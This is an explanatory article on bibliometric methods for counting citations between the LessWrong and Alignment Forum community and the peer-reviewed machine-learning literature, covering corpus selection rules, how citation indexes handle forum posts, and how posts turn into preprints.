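# Citation flows between alignment forums and the machine-learning literature: what bibliometric studies show

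## The two literatures and what a citation flow measures

Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, appears in two bodies of writing. One developed on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where authors publish essays and research notes without formal peer review. The other is the machine-learning literature, which includes papers accepted by refereed conferences and journals, as well as preprints that researchers post before peer review or without it. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers several ways to estimate how much the two draw on each other, most of which start from the references that authors give.

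### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is the older of the two sites and much broader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its declared subject is human rationality. AI became a topic through Yudkowsky, whose writing, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*, attracted people interested in both. Anyone can open an account and post on practically any topic, and most of the filtering comes after publication. Commenters may well find flaws in an argument, but nobody has to check it before it is posted. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with a high score ("karma") count for more. Moderators give prominence to posts that suit the site's interests, will not date quickly, and try to explain rather than persuade. Each week they also pick about three posts for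 a curated list.

The Alignment Forum is narrower. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from about 2015. It launched on 29 October 2018, and Habryka (2018), then LessWrong's lead developer, presented it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical alignment research. The forum's FAQ, also titled *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put membership at only 50 to 100 people around 2021. They came from companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as MIRI, academic centres, and the circles around these. Members post without review and can promote other people's posts to the forum. A job in alignment research does not by itself earn membership, and a LessWrong user who complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* was told that the forum almost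 never accepts applications and prefers to invite people.

Posts by non-members go through a queue. According to *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*, they are accepted or refused within three days, and a refusal comes with at least one sentence of explanation. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision. The FAQ describes readers' ratings of posts as "peer review", and its quotation marks are appropriate because this is curation by people who know the subject. At a journal, referees report on a text and an editor can withhold publication until the author has dealt with their objections. In what follows, a forum post is any text published on either site without formal peer review.

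The same team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on a shared database. *Welcome and FAQ*, another copy of the forum's FAQ, explains that anything posted to the Alignment Forum also goes automatically to LessWrong. Most LessWrong posts never reach the Alignment Forum. Each Alignment Forum post therefore has two web addresses, and a careless reference count will treat it as two texts.

### Machine-learning papers and preprints

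Machine-learning researchers work mostly in universities and company laboratories. They publish mainly at annual conferences, which serve the role that journals serve in most sciences. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, reviewers assess each submission and an area chair weighs their reviews. The area chairs' judgement largely determines which papers are accepted, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

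For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the accepted main-track papers of ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. NeurIPS accounts for 1,898 of these papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, or about one in five submissions in 2020 and one in four in 2025. Refereed journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, also accept papers, and do so all year round. NeurIPS gave 88 journal papers a place at its meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). A peer-reviewed ML paper is one accepted by any refereed machine-learning conference or journal.

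The two literatures differ in size, which matters for what follows. The ten conferences Silva studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. According to its FAQ, the Alignment Forum gathered roughly two thousand posts in its first three years. LessWrong as a whole has far more posts, but many of them are unrelated to AI.

arXiv, a public preprint server, sits between the forums and the refereed venues. Its moderators are volunteers with expertise in the subject who check papers quickly, and a paper goes up without any action from a moderator who sees no problem, as *Volunteer Moderators* explains. They check topic and scholarly form, and arXiv states explicitly that this is not peer review. Since October 2025, however, survey articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, under the rule announced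 in *Attention Authors* (2025). The rule probably restricts alignment writing more than most machine-learning writing, because so much of what the forums publish is argument and synthesis.

Some work moves between the two literatures. Scott Garrabrant's forum post on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it) grew into a preprint with David Manheim, which Manheim estimates took roughly a hundred more hours of work. arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's forum post on how a small neural network suddenly learns to generalise, the second time in a version typeset like a conventional paper. When a post does become a preprint, later authors can cite either version, and a reference to the preprint doesn't show that the work began on a forum.

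Some authors stay on the forums because the conferences suit their work badly. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned refereed journal, make this case in *An Alignment Journal*. They argue that peer review of alignment research is patchy, partly because some kinds of work lack suitable reviewers, and that conceptual work which improves no benchmark score is unlikely to be accepted at a machine-learning conference. They add that forums and preprint servers are faster but generally cannot certify quality. Riedel and MacKinlay have an interest in promoting their journal, but if they are right, which literature a piece of work appears in depends on its type at least as much as on its quality.

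Acceptance by a conference also doesn't settle whether a result is right. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits mainstream AI research with shared benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and "rigorous (if imperfect) peer review". He also coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test (a deliberate attempt to make the system fail) of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person is very little evidence, and his 95% confidence interval for the share that did runs up to 27.8%. The result is still a reason not to assume that a refereed paper has been verified.

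### Why count citations between them

Citation counts are of interest partly because of the forums' ties to two communities. LessWrong is the main gathering place of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, and it helped to form effective altruism, whose followers try to put money and careers where they will do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong; by 2020 the figure was 8.2%. Critics think that AI safety research inherited assumptions from both communities. Silva, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces its intellectual roots to a bundle of ideologies that includes the two, and regards the field's neglect of racism as a product of those roots. Meanwhile the field has moved into the mainstream. Safety research made up 0.5% of the papers in Silva's collection in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025,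 according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. This raises the question of whether AI safety research still depends on the communities it grew up with. References look like evidence because they are public and easy to count. A critic could point to frequent references to forum posts as a sign of continuing dependence, and a defender could point to their rarity. Silva makes neither argument; her case rests on intellectual history and on what the papers study. Either argument would also have to show that citations track dependence, since authors can cite texts they didn't need and omit ones they did.

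### References, citations and flows

A reference and a citation are one link seen from its two ends. The citing text gives a reference; the cited text receives a citation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, a study of who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, supply a handy example. Their bibliography contains an entry for "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings", a post of 2022, with its web address and the date on which they looked at it. Their study therefore gives one reference to the Alignment Forum, and the post receives one citation. (The entry names the forum itself as the author, which hints at the trouble that citation indexes, the databases of texts and the references between them, have with such posts.)

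Many such links together form a citation network, a graph in which each text is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing text to the cited one. When a citation does pass on an idea, the idea moves in the opposite direction, from the cited text to the citing one. The arrows mostly point back in time, since authors cite what already exists, but an arrow from a forum post can point forward because an author can edit the post years later and add a link to something newer.

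A citation flow is the number of citations from one group of texts to another. Two groups have four flows, two between them and one within each. The two flows between groups need separate counts because they can differ enormously. Nobody appears to have published all four numbers for the forums and peer-reviewed machine learning, so the figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | To forum-community texts | To other ML texts | All references given |
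|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From forum-community texts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| From other ML texts | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All citations received | 690 | 9,310 | 10,000 |

Each row shows where a group's references go, and each column shows where a group's citations come from. The simplest summary is the share of each group's references that go to the other group. Forum-community authors give 40% of their references to other machine-learning work, and other machine-learning authors give 1% of theirs to the forum community. By this measure, forum-community authors are forty times as attentive to the other group's work as that group is to theirs.

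That conclusion is much too strong, because the two groups offer very different amounts to cite. Forum-community texts receive 690 of the 10,000 citations, or 6.9%. If authors had no preference for either group, both sides would give about 6.9% of their references to forum-community texts and 93.1% to the rest of machine learning. The crossing shares would then be 93.1% for the forum community and 6.9% for the rest of machine learning, and someone who compared only those raw shares would report a large imbalance even though no author had a preference.

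The usual remedy is to divide the observed number of references by the number that indifference would produce. For references from group A to group B:

observed ÷ expected = (references from A to B × all references) ÷ (all references from A × all citations received by B)

A result of 1 means that authors in A cite B as often as they would if they were indifferent between the two literatures, and a result below 1 means that they cite it less. Other machine-learning authors give 9,000 references, of which 6.9%, or 621, would go to the forum community if they were indifferent. Only 90 do, so the ratio is 90/621, or about 0.14. Forum-community authors give 1,000 references, of which 931 would go to other machine learning if they were indifferent. Only 400 do, so the ratio is 400/931, or about 0.43. Both groups under-cite each other, and the machine-learning side does so more, but the two ratios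 differ by a factor of about three, while the unadjusted citation rates differ by a factor of forty.

The same calculation applies to citations within each group. Forum-community authors cite their own group 600 times against an expected 69, a ratio of about 8.7. For other machine learning, the figure is 8,910 against 8,379, or about 1.06. That group receives 93.1% of all citations, so its ratio could not exceed 1.07 even if its authors never cited a forum text. The ratio for such a large group therefore stays close to 1 however strongly its authors favour their own group's work.

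The ratio also depends on how often each group cites itself, because the expected numbers are calculated from all the citations a group receives, including its own. If the forum-community authors instead gave only 100 references to their own group and 900 to other machine learning, while the machine-learning authors still gave the forum community 90 of their 9,000 references, the forum community would receive 190 citations instead of 690. The expected flow from machine learning would fall from 621 to 171, and the ratio would rise from 0.14 to 0.53. A ratio reported without the citation table behind it can therefore be about as misleading as a raw share.

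Filling in the table is harder than dividing the numbers in it. Forum authors often link to a source mid-sentence and give no bibliography, so an analyst has to decide whether a hyperlink counts as a reference. The analyst also has to decide which group a conference paper belongs to when its author posts regularly on LessWrong.

Direct counts of this kind are one of four ways to measure the connection. The second is to use an algorithm to sort papers into clusters by their citation links, as researchers do at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Publications in each CSET cluster cite one another more than they cite publications outside it. The third is to study co-authorship, as Roytburg and Miller do. The fourth is to compare wording, looking for terms and ideas that pass from one literature into the other without a citation.

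## Choosing which papers count as AI safety research

Researchers counting citations between the forums and the rest of machine learning must first decide which papers to include, and that decision can determine the result. They have selected papers by why their authors wrote them, by the phrases they contain, and by asking experts for a list. Depending on the method, AI safety research up to 2019 amounts to 74 documents or more than 3,000.

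### Selection by motive

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) gives the most detailed account of selecting papers by motive. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel built the database mainly to help donors assess organisations they might fund, and as a base for later reviews of the field.

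Riedel and Deibel count a paper as AI safety research if concern about the safety of transformative AI motivated it and it contributes substantively to that problem. The paper need not mention transformative AI, but they exclude it if its authors would probably have written it even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Including every relevant paper would have brought in far too many, such as everything on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make errors). Requiring an explicit mention would have penalised authors who avoid discussing transformative AI for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel concede that judging motives is subjective.

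The paper must also be written for other researchers and meet a quality standard low enough that anything on arXiv would pass. The standard is higher for forum and blog posts, which count only if they have become notable in the community.

At its release the database held about 930 items. Riedel and Deibel tried to be comprehensive only for formal research published since 2016 by seventeen organisations that work at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. These include DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. This research makes up about 360 of the items and includes preprints and white papers as well as refereed papers. They collected the other 570 or so items, which are older work, work from elsewhere and web content, much less systematically. Most of their analysis uses only the 360.

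In a reply under the post, the database's compilers counted 358 web items, including 106 from the Alignment Forum and 38 from LessWrong. Forum posts thus make up about 15% of the database, but the compilers excluded all of them from the analysis because they had gathered them too haphazardly. The exclusion was sensible, but it means that their comparisons of organisations can't show anything about the forums.

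The citation figures have a similar limit, because they don't show who cited a paper or when. They therefore can't be used to separate citations by forum authors from citations by other machine-learning researchers. Riedel and Deibel took each paper's total citations from Google Scholar and divided them equally among the organisations that had employed its authors or funded it. A paper with 90 citations and three such organisations adds 30 to each. This avoids counting joint papers several times, although Riedel and Deibel say the real contributions were unlikely to be equal.

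A reader called Jacob, apparently the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, questioned the database's selection in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Riedel and Deibel's post. The database included AugMix, a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but left out another paper from the same year with the same first author, on how image classifiers cope with common corruptions. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He also argued that most of the included CHAI and DeepMind papers would fail the counterfactual test too, and that judging motives can amount to judging an organisation's brand.

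Riedel accepted that the rule could favour organisations, provisionally added the missing papers, and said that a stricter reading would also remove most of the DeepMind robustness papers. Riedel also explained that a MIRI paper would spell out its connection to transformative AI, making it easier for a non-expert to see. So in practice, the motive rule partly selects for authors who write the way the community expects.

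An author's affiliation didn't always decide whether a paper counted. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt both worked at Oxford institutes on the list of seventeen, but their 2019 report on moral uncertainty is labeled "not TAI safety research" in *TAI safety research*, a copy of the database's labels on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) used the same labels to test how well outsiders could apply the rule. Their benchmark has eleven text-classification tasks, one of which is to predict whether the database's compilers had accepted a work. Crowdworkers scored 0.609 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions and equals 1 when every label matches. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 0.656 with instructions and some labelled examples. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 0.344. The crowdworkers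 beat GPT-3 on eight of the eleven tasks, but not on this one. Their score suggests that a second team would struggle to rebuild the database from the written rule alone, but it doesn't show that two safety researchers would disagree, because the crowdworkers were not experts.

### How posts reverse the trend from 2019 to 2020

Riedel and Deibel divide the field into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. They were surprised to find fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019. The size of the drop depends on whose papers are counted, and the total rises instead if forum posts are included.

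| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal, from the seventeen organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal, from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal and web items together | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The label on the last row is an interpretation. Riedel and Deibel write that the numbers would rise "if we were to include web content", and then give "125 such papers in 2019 and 161 in 2020", which could be totals for all organisations or counts of web items alone. Totals seem more likely, because the other reading would put 286 of the database's 358 web items in technical safety in just two years, leaving 72 for every other year and all of meta safety. If the figures are totals, web items rose from 33 to 79. If they are web items alone, the totals are 217 and 243, a rise of 12%. On either reading, technical safety research grew from 2019 to 2020 when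 web content is included.

On the more likely reading of Riedel and Deibel's figures, web content made up 26% of technical safety work in 2019 and 49% in 2020. Part of that increase is probably due to uneven collection, since they call their inclusion of posts "very haphazard". They also note that a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, so adding the two together gives only a rough measure.

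Formal papers from outside the seventeen organisations rose from 19 to 32 over the same year, which is why the second row falls so much less than the first. Late reporting might explain some of the fall, because organisations had not yet heard about all their researchers' recent papers and review articles list only earlier work. But it should also have reduced meta safety, which didn't fall. Riedel and Deibel also considered a move towards blog posts and the effects of the pandemic, and thought their data didn't strongly support any explanation. A corpus without posts cannot distinguish a field that is moving to the forums from one that is shrinking.

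### Selection by topic

Selecting papers by searching an index for phrases avoids guesswork about motives. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote search queries for eleven areas, from AI ethics and fairness to reward hacking (a system scoring well in a way its designers did not intend). They adjusted the queries in Scopus, a large index of mostly refereed publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then also ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar. Their data stop at 2019, so they don't show recent trends, but the method is still common.

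The 90% target limits irrelevant results but does not show how many relevant papers the queries missed. Most of the queries also searched all fields, which in Scopus include the reference list, so a paper could qualify because of the title of a work it cited.

The robustness query was "adversarial examples", a topic that Riedel and Deibel did not want to include wholesale. The value alignment query required the word "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper without that word in any of its fields. The resulting collection differs greatly from what the forums discuss. The journals with the most technical safety articles were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and 929 papers had fuzzy systems among their keywords. Juric and colleagues warned that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments.

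Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much narrower query. They searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords and arrived at 608 documents from 1995 to 20 June 2025. Of these, 496 (81.58%) date from 2021 or later, a period they describe as the last five years, though it is closer to four and a half. The field has certainly grown, but some of the increase may come from researchers who started to call existing kinds of work "AI safety".

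The two Scopus studies produced very different estimates of the field's size. Azmi and colleagues collected 74 documents published by the end of 2019. Juric and colleagues must have collected at least 3,052 published by the same date, because that many have "machine learning" as a keyword. That is about forty times as many, although some of the larger collection may come from the other two databases.

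The narrow search also gives different results from the motive rule. For 2016 to 2020, it finds 100 documents, while Riedel and Deibel found roughly 360 at seventeen organisations alone. From 2019 to 2020, its count rises 23%, from 31 to 38, while theirs falls 32%. The comparison is rough because Azmi's documents include work on ethics and governance, and the 2020 papers had more than four years to reach the index.

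Azmi's list of the twenty most cited documents shows the problems with a phrase search. It includes a paper on a framework for explaining AI systems, which happens to have the acronym SAFE-AI, and a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is absent even though its title contains the search phrase. Riedel and Deibel name OpenAI among the largest contributors to technical safety, but it is missing from Azmi's list of institutions with seven or more documents. The University of Louisville and Oxford share first place on that list with 25 documents each, and a single Louisville author, Roman Yampolskiy, also has 25 in the collection.

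An analyst using a corpus like this can count references from papers to forum posts, but not references from posts to papers, because the posts are not in the index. A broad query also lowers the measured share of forum references, because it adds papers on topics such as fuzzy systems, whose authors may not know about LessWrong.

### Selection by experts

People who know the field can compile a single list of posts and papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) does this for the year to 30 November 2025. It covers technical work meant to prevent AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and leaves out policy and most work on misuse.

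The accompanying page, *Methodology*, lists where the candidates came from. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post filed under "AI". It added several people's link collections, some conference pages and a year of Twitter posts. A language model made a first selection but systematically missed relevant items, so the team loosened the filter and checked what remained by hand. The team then sorted the results into about 70 research agendas and asked 50 researchers for a quick review.

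By one count, the team scraped over 2,000 links and kept about 700, or roughly a third. Another count on the same page gives 3,300 candidates and about 800 links in the finished review, or roughly a quarter.

The review's growth does not measure the field's growth. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while its authors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase must come from searching harder, as the authors acknowledge. The use of language models also introduced errors. A commenter from one of the organisations in the review found invented titles attached to correct links, and a critique that did not seem to exist. These errors matter little to someone browsing, but an analyst who matches references by title would miss the works with invented titles.

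The review also considers every Alignment Forum post, while an arXiv paper must contain one of three phrases, have a listed author or appear in somebody's links. The team will probably miss a robustness paper by an unknown PhD student who avoids the phrase "AI safety". The list therefore probably overstates how much of the field's work appears on the forums. It is still a better starting point than Scopus for counting references from posts to papers, because it contains both.

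### How the rule changes the measured forum share

Selecting papers by topic can give a very different result from selecting them by motive. Suppose that 1,000 papers deal with robustness, and that concern about transformative AI motivated 100 of them. Of those 100 papers, 40 cite at least one forum post, and 9 of the other 900 do. An analyst who selects by topic finds that 49 of 1,000 papers, or 4.9%, cite the forums. An analyst who selects by motive, and judges every motive correctly, finds that 40 of 100 do, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes robustness researchers in general and the second describes people who already share the forums' main concern.

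Analysts cannot observe motives, so they have to rely on signs such as an employer, a turn of phrase or a reference to a forum post. Suppose an analyst accepts every paper with a forum reference and recognises half of the 60 motivated papers that have no forum reference. The corpus then has 49 + 30 = 79 papers, and 62% of them cite the forums. This figure is partly circular, because forum references were used to decide which papers to count.

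Riedel and Deibel don't mention using references in this way, but their search had a milder form of the problem. They found papers by asking the safety organisations and by going through reviews and reading lists, some of which, like Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, appear on the forums. This made it harder to find authors unknown in those circles, who are probably also less likely to cite a forum post. Riedel later considered including papers that other work on transformative AI safety cites heavily, but didn't because checking would take too long. Including them might have made the database better for donors, but a study of citation flows based on it would have been partly circular, because some papers would have been selected for being cited.

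Some people select papers by citation. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Corm (2026) started with about 350 papers that Anthropic's model Claude had found, collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of them, and had Claude keep those it confidently judged to be AI safety research. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. Corm warns that it leans towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. It is useful for finding literature but poorly suited to measuring citation flows, because almost every paper beyond the first 350 had to cite at least three of them to be included. If forum authors wrote much of the starting set, the field will seem to depend on them more than it does.

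Someone could easily test the motive rule by comparing the number of forum references in the accepted and rejected papers, because Riedel and Deibel kept the papers they rejected in the same library, under the tag "NotSafety". The rejected papers came from the same reviews and bibliographies as the accepted ones, which puts them closer to the forums than most machine-learning papers are. The difference would therefore probably be smaller than the one between the accepted papers and machine learning at large.

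## Counting references to forum posts in machine-learning papers

The large citation indexes are poorly suited to counting how often machine-learning papers cite forum posts. They cover scholarly papers far better than web pages, and some discard any reference they can't match to a record. Nobody appears to have published a count made another way, either for machine learning as a whole or for a small sample of safety papers.

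Several projects have come close to counting references to forum posts. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from official conference proceedings, but not their reference lists. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it describes them as central to safety discussions in certain communities. It lists this as a limitation and suggests that a more complete review would analyse what the forums publish, but that analysis would not show how often papers cite them.

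Another group came closest to counting these references. They used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and mid-2026 by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 as AI safety. They retrieved the full text of nearly all the safety papers and searched the first pages and acknowledgments for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 papers had a verified tie to one of these. The group suggested studying citation flow in future work. They could use the papers they already have to compare how often the 600 and the remaining 1,700 or so cite the forums. If forum references are rare among the 1,700, most of the field's recent growth has come from authors who rarely cite the forums.

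### What happens to a reference in each index

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* cites the Alignment Forum post on outer and inner misalignment without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for articles. The post's web address contains a 17-character code that is the same on LessWrong's copy. An analyst can use this code to recognise the two copies as one text, but the citation indexes use other information to match references.

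OpenAlex is a free index of about 322 million works. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the index takes a paper's reference list from sources such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and can also extract references from the PDFs of open-access papers. It tries to match each reference to a work it already has, first by DOI and otherwise by details such as the title, which is less reliable. If OpenAlex has no record of the cited work, it drops the reference. The misalignment post would therefore lose its citation unless OpenAlex had a record of it. Even then the match could fail, because the entry names a website where the author's name should be.

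Semantic Scholar, a free index from the Allen Institute for AI, relies more heavily on the PDF. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software extracts the text, uses an image of each page to locate regions such as tables and paragraphs, and labels pieces of text as titles, author names or bibliography entries. The software splits each bibliography entry into its parts and compares the title and authors with those of the papers in its database, allowing for small differences. In January 2023 the database held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links.

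This method compares titles and authors, so it has very little to compare when a reference consists only of a web address. A link in a footnote is even harder to count, because it may never reach the bibliography. The misalignment post has a usable title, but it can't receive a citation unless the database has a record for it. Semantic Scholar gets its records from more than 50 sources, including publishers, preprint servers, Crossref and its own web crawler. A post with a PDF version on a preprint server is much more likely to have a record than one that exists only as a web page.

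Scopus is more useful here because it keeps some of the references that it can't match. According to the help page *What are Scopus secondary documents?*, Scopus stores works found only in reference lists as "secondary documents". Users can't open these or read an abstract, and they can search only certain fields for some of them. An analyst can search the reference lists of indexed papers for part of a web address, which is how researchers have counted citations to other material that Scopus doesn't index.

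Indexes can lose many other kinds of references in this way. The same bibliography lists a code repository with the company Anthropic as its author, which an index could lose for the same reasons. The number of unmatched references therefore doesn't show how many forum posts a paper cites. Suppose a paper has 60 references, an index matches 48 of them, and four of the other 12 are forum posts. The forum share calculated from the index would be 0 of 48, but the actual share is 4 of 60, or 6.7%.

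Comparisons between indexes don't help much with this problem. *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?* compares how many references the two services record for over 37 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023, and finds that OpenAlex could benefit from Semantic Scholar's data. It cites earlier work that found OpenAlex has about as many source references as Scopus and Web of Science. A source reference points to a work in the same index, so an index can do well on this measure and still miss every forum post. The comparison also covers journal articles, whereas most machine-learning papers appear at conferences.

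### Why Google Scholar lists some posts

Google Scholar is harder to predict than the other three. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, including technical reports and preprints. LessWrong as a whole clearly doesn't meet this condition, while the Alignment Forum has a better case. The guidelines also call for each page to give its title, author and publication date in tags that software can read. If any of the three is missing, Google Scholar ignores the tags and works from the page's layout, treating the largest text at the top as the title.

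Google Scholar has nevertheless listed some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a separate site with some of the same authors and readers. Users noticed that many of the listings had the wrong title. One user who works in search-engine optimisation blamed the missing tags and recommended adding them to every post. A developer was willing to add them but worried that Google might treat them as spam, because most of the forum's content isn't academic. The developer also pointed out that many users don't post under their real names.

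Another user thought there was a simpler explanation, that Google Scholar had found the posts because academics, including that user, had cited them. If this is right, the listings can't be used to measure what proportion of posts get cited, because uncited posts are much less likely to be listed.

A search of Google Scholar restricted to the Effective Altruism Forum's web address returned about 48 results. This number is of limited use because such a search covers only what Google Scholar considers the primary version of each work, and usually estimates the total from a small fraction of the index. Google Scholar advises site owners to look up several dozen titles instead. An analyst could do the same for the Alignment Forum by drawing 50 posts at random and searching for each title, preferably with the author's name, since some titles are very ordinary.

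In January 2023, a LessWrong user asked for an easy way to cite posts in academic papers, like the ready-made references that the mathematics site MathOverflow provides. Someone replied that producing the text of a reference is easy, but that it is much less useful unless Google Scholar and the services built on citation data recognise the post, which is hard to achieve. The essayist Gwern then listed the tags that had got his website into Google Scholar. He still sometimes has to merge entries by hand when Google Scholar treats one essay as several works.

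Authors also differ in how they describe posts. Someone writing a dissertation on AI and law asked on LessWrong how to justify citing the site. One person replied that posts resemble different kinds of source, from news reports to papers without peer review, depending on the author and the post. Another had cited LessWrong as a blog, using an option in the reference manager Zotero. An analyst who searched bibliographies for the words "forum post" would miss that reference.

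### Posts that become preprints

Forum users often advise each other to take a more drastic step and put their better posts on arXiv. A post from August 2022 argued at length that a preprint is easier to find and can accumulate citations that Google Scholar displays, which attracts more readers. It also argued that people writing for a machine-learning venue gain more credibility by citing an arXiv paper than by citing a forum post. A commenter who used to prepare summaries of evidence for companies and governments added that these summaries almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication repositories.

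The work needed to put a forum post on arXiv varies widely. According to the August 2022 post, the submission itself takes under an hour if everything goes well. In the comments, one author estimated that he had spent less than 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents, and he had logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. David Manheim, who worked on the conversion with him, spent perhaps another 20 to 60. Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations improved the work, but that the more scholarly style and the struggle with page margins did not. Dan Hendrycks recommended against putting most work on arXiv if it had taken less than 300 hours. arXiv can also reject a paper after the work is done, as happened to Neel Nanda and to another author, who paid for the conversion of a long series of posts and then put it in a different repository.

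A preprint doesn't guarantee citations either. Manheim listed three papers that had begun as forum work. His paper with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by August 2022. The other two had been on arXiv since the previous year, but Manheim had not yet found any citations of them on Google. Three papers are very weak evidence, but they don't fit well with one commenter's view that alignment research is cut off from machine learning largely because academic databases don't contain it. A proper test would compare posts that became preprints with similar posts that didn't, though this would be difficult because authors presumably convert their strongest posts.

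The more serious problem for citation counts is that a preprint draws citations that would otherwise have gone to the post. Suppose an idea first appears in a forum post, and its author puts a paper version on arXiv two years later. In the first two years, six papers cite the post. In the next two, 24 papers cite the idea, 20 through the preprint and four through the post. Citations to the post have fallen by a third, even though four times as many papers cite the idea.

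The remedy is to match posts with their later versions and report two totals, which in this example are 10 references to the forum and 30 to work that began there. The second total may include citations of material that was never in the original post, because Manheim extended the Goodhart post to cover points on which he disagreed with Garrabrant.

Indexes can make this matching harder. Kinney and colleagues explain that Semantic Scholar tries to merge versions of the same paper by comparing titles, abstracts, author names and venues. This helps when counting all the citations to a piece of work. But if an index had a record for a post and merged it with the preprint's, the combined total would no longer show which version people had cited.

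### How to do the count properly

Scholars cite government reports, as they do forum posts, but citation indexes usually leave both out. Bickley, Kousha and Thelwall (2019), in *Can the impact of grey literature be assessed?*, searched for citations to 97,150 UK government publications from 2013 to 2017. They found that searching Scopus by title worked badly because many titles were too short. A search of reference lists for the title of one report, "Ahead of the curve", produced 1,288 results, almost all wrong. A search for part of the report's web address produced one result, which was correct.

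Bickley and colleagues used web addresses for the whole collection. In the subject areas that scholars cited most, more than 10% of the publications had at least one citation in Scopus in most years, and 22% of healthcare publications from 2013 did. The equivalent figure for forums would be the share of posts that at least one paper cites, not the share of papers that cite a post.

They also checked their results by comparing automatic and manual counts for 50 publications with at least one Scopus citation. The check couldn't detect publications that the search had missed entirely, because those weren't in the sample. An analyst counting forum references should therefore also read some complete reference lists in which the software found nothing.

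A quick search of the same kind in Scopus, using the forums' web addresses and a list of machine-learning conferences, could give a rough minimum. It would miss references without an address and papers that Scopus doesn't index. A sound count would search the papers themselves, including footnotes and appendices as well as the bibliography. It should use the final conference version of each paper, because the large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and an author might leave out a reference to their own post until the paper has been accepted.

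A search for only the two current web addresses would miss some references. LessWrong's older posts originally had a different form of address, and readers can also reach posts through GreaterWrong, an independent site that displays the same content. Some authors link to archived copies or to the old Agent Foundations Forum. The count should exclude links to user profiles and topic pages, which aren't posts, and keep links to the Effective Altruism Forum separate. Long web addresses tend to break across lines in a PDF, and Bickley and colleagues found that this caused missed matches in Google Books. Removing the line breaks and searching for the post's 17-character code would recover many of the links to newer posts.

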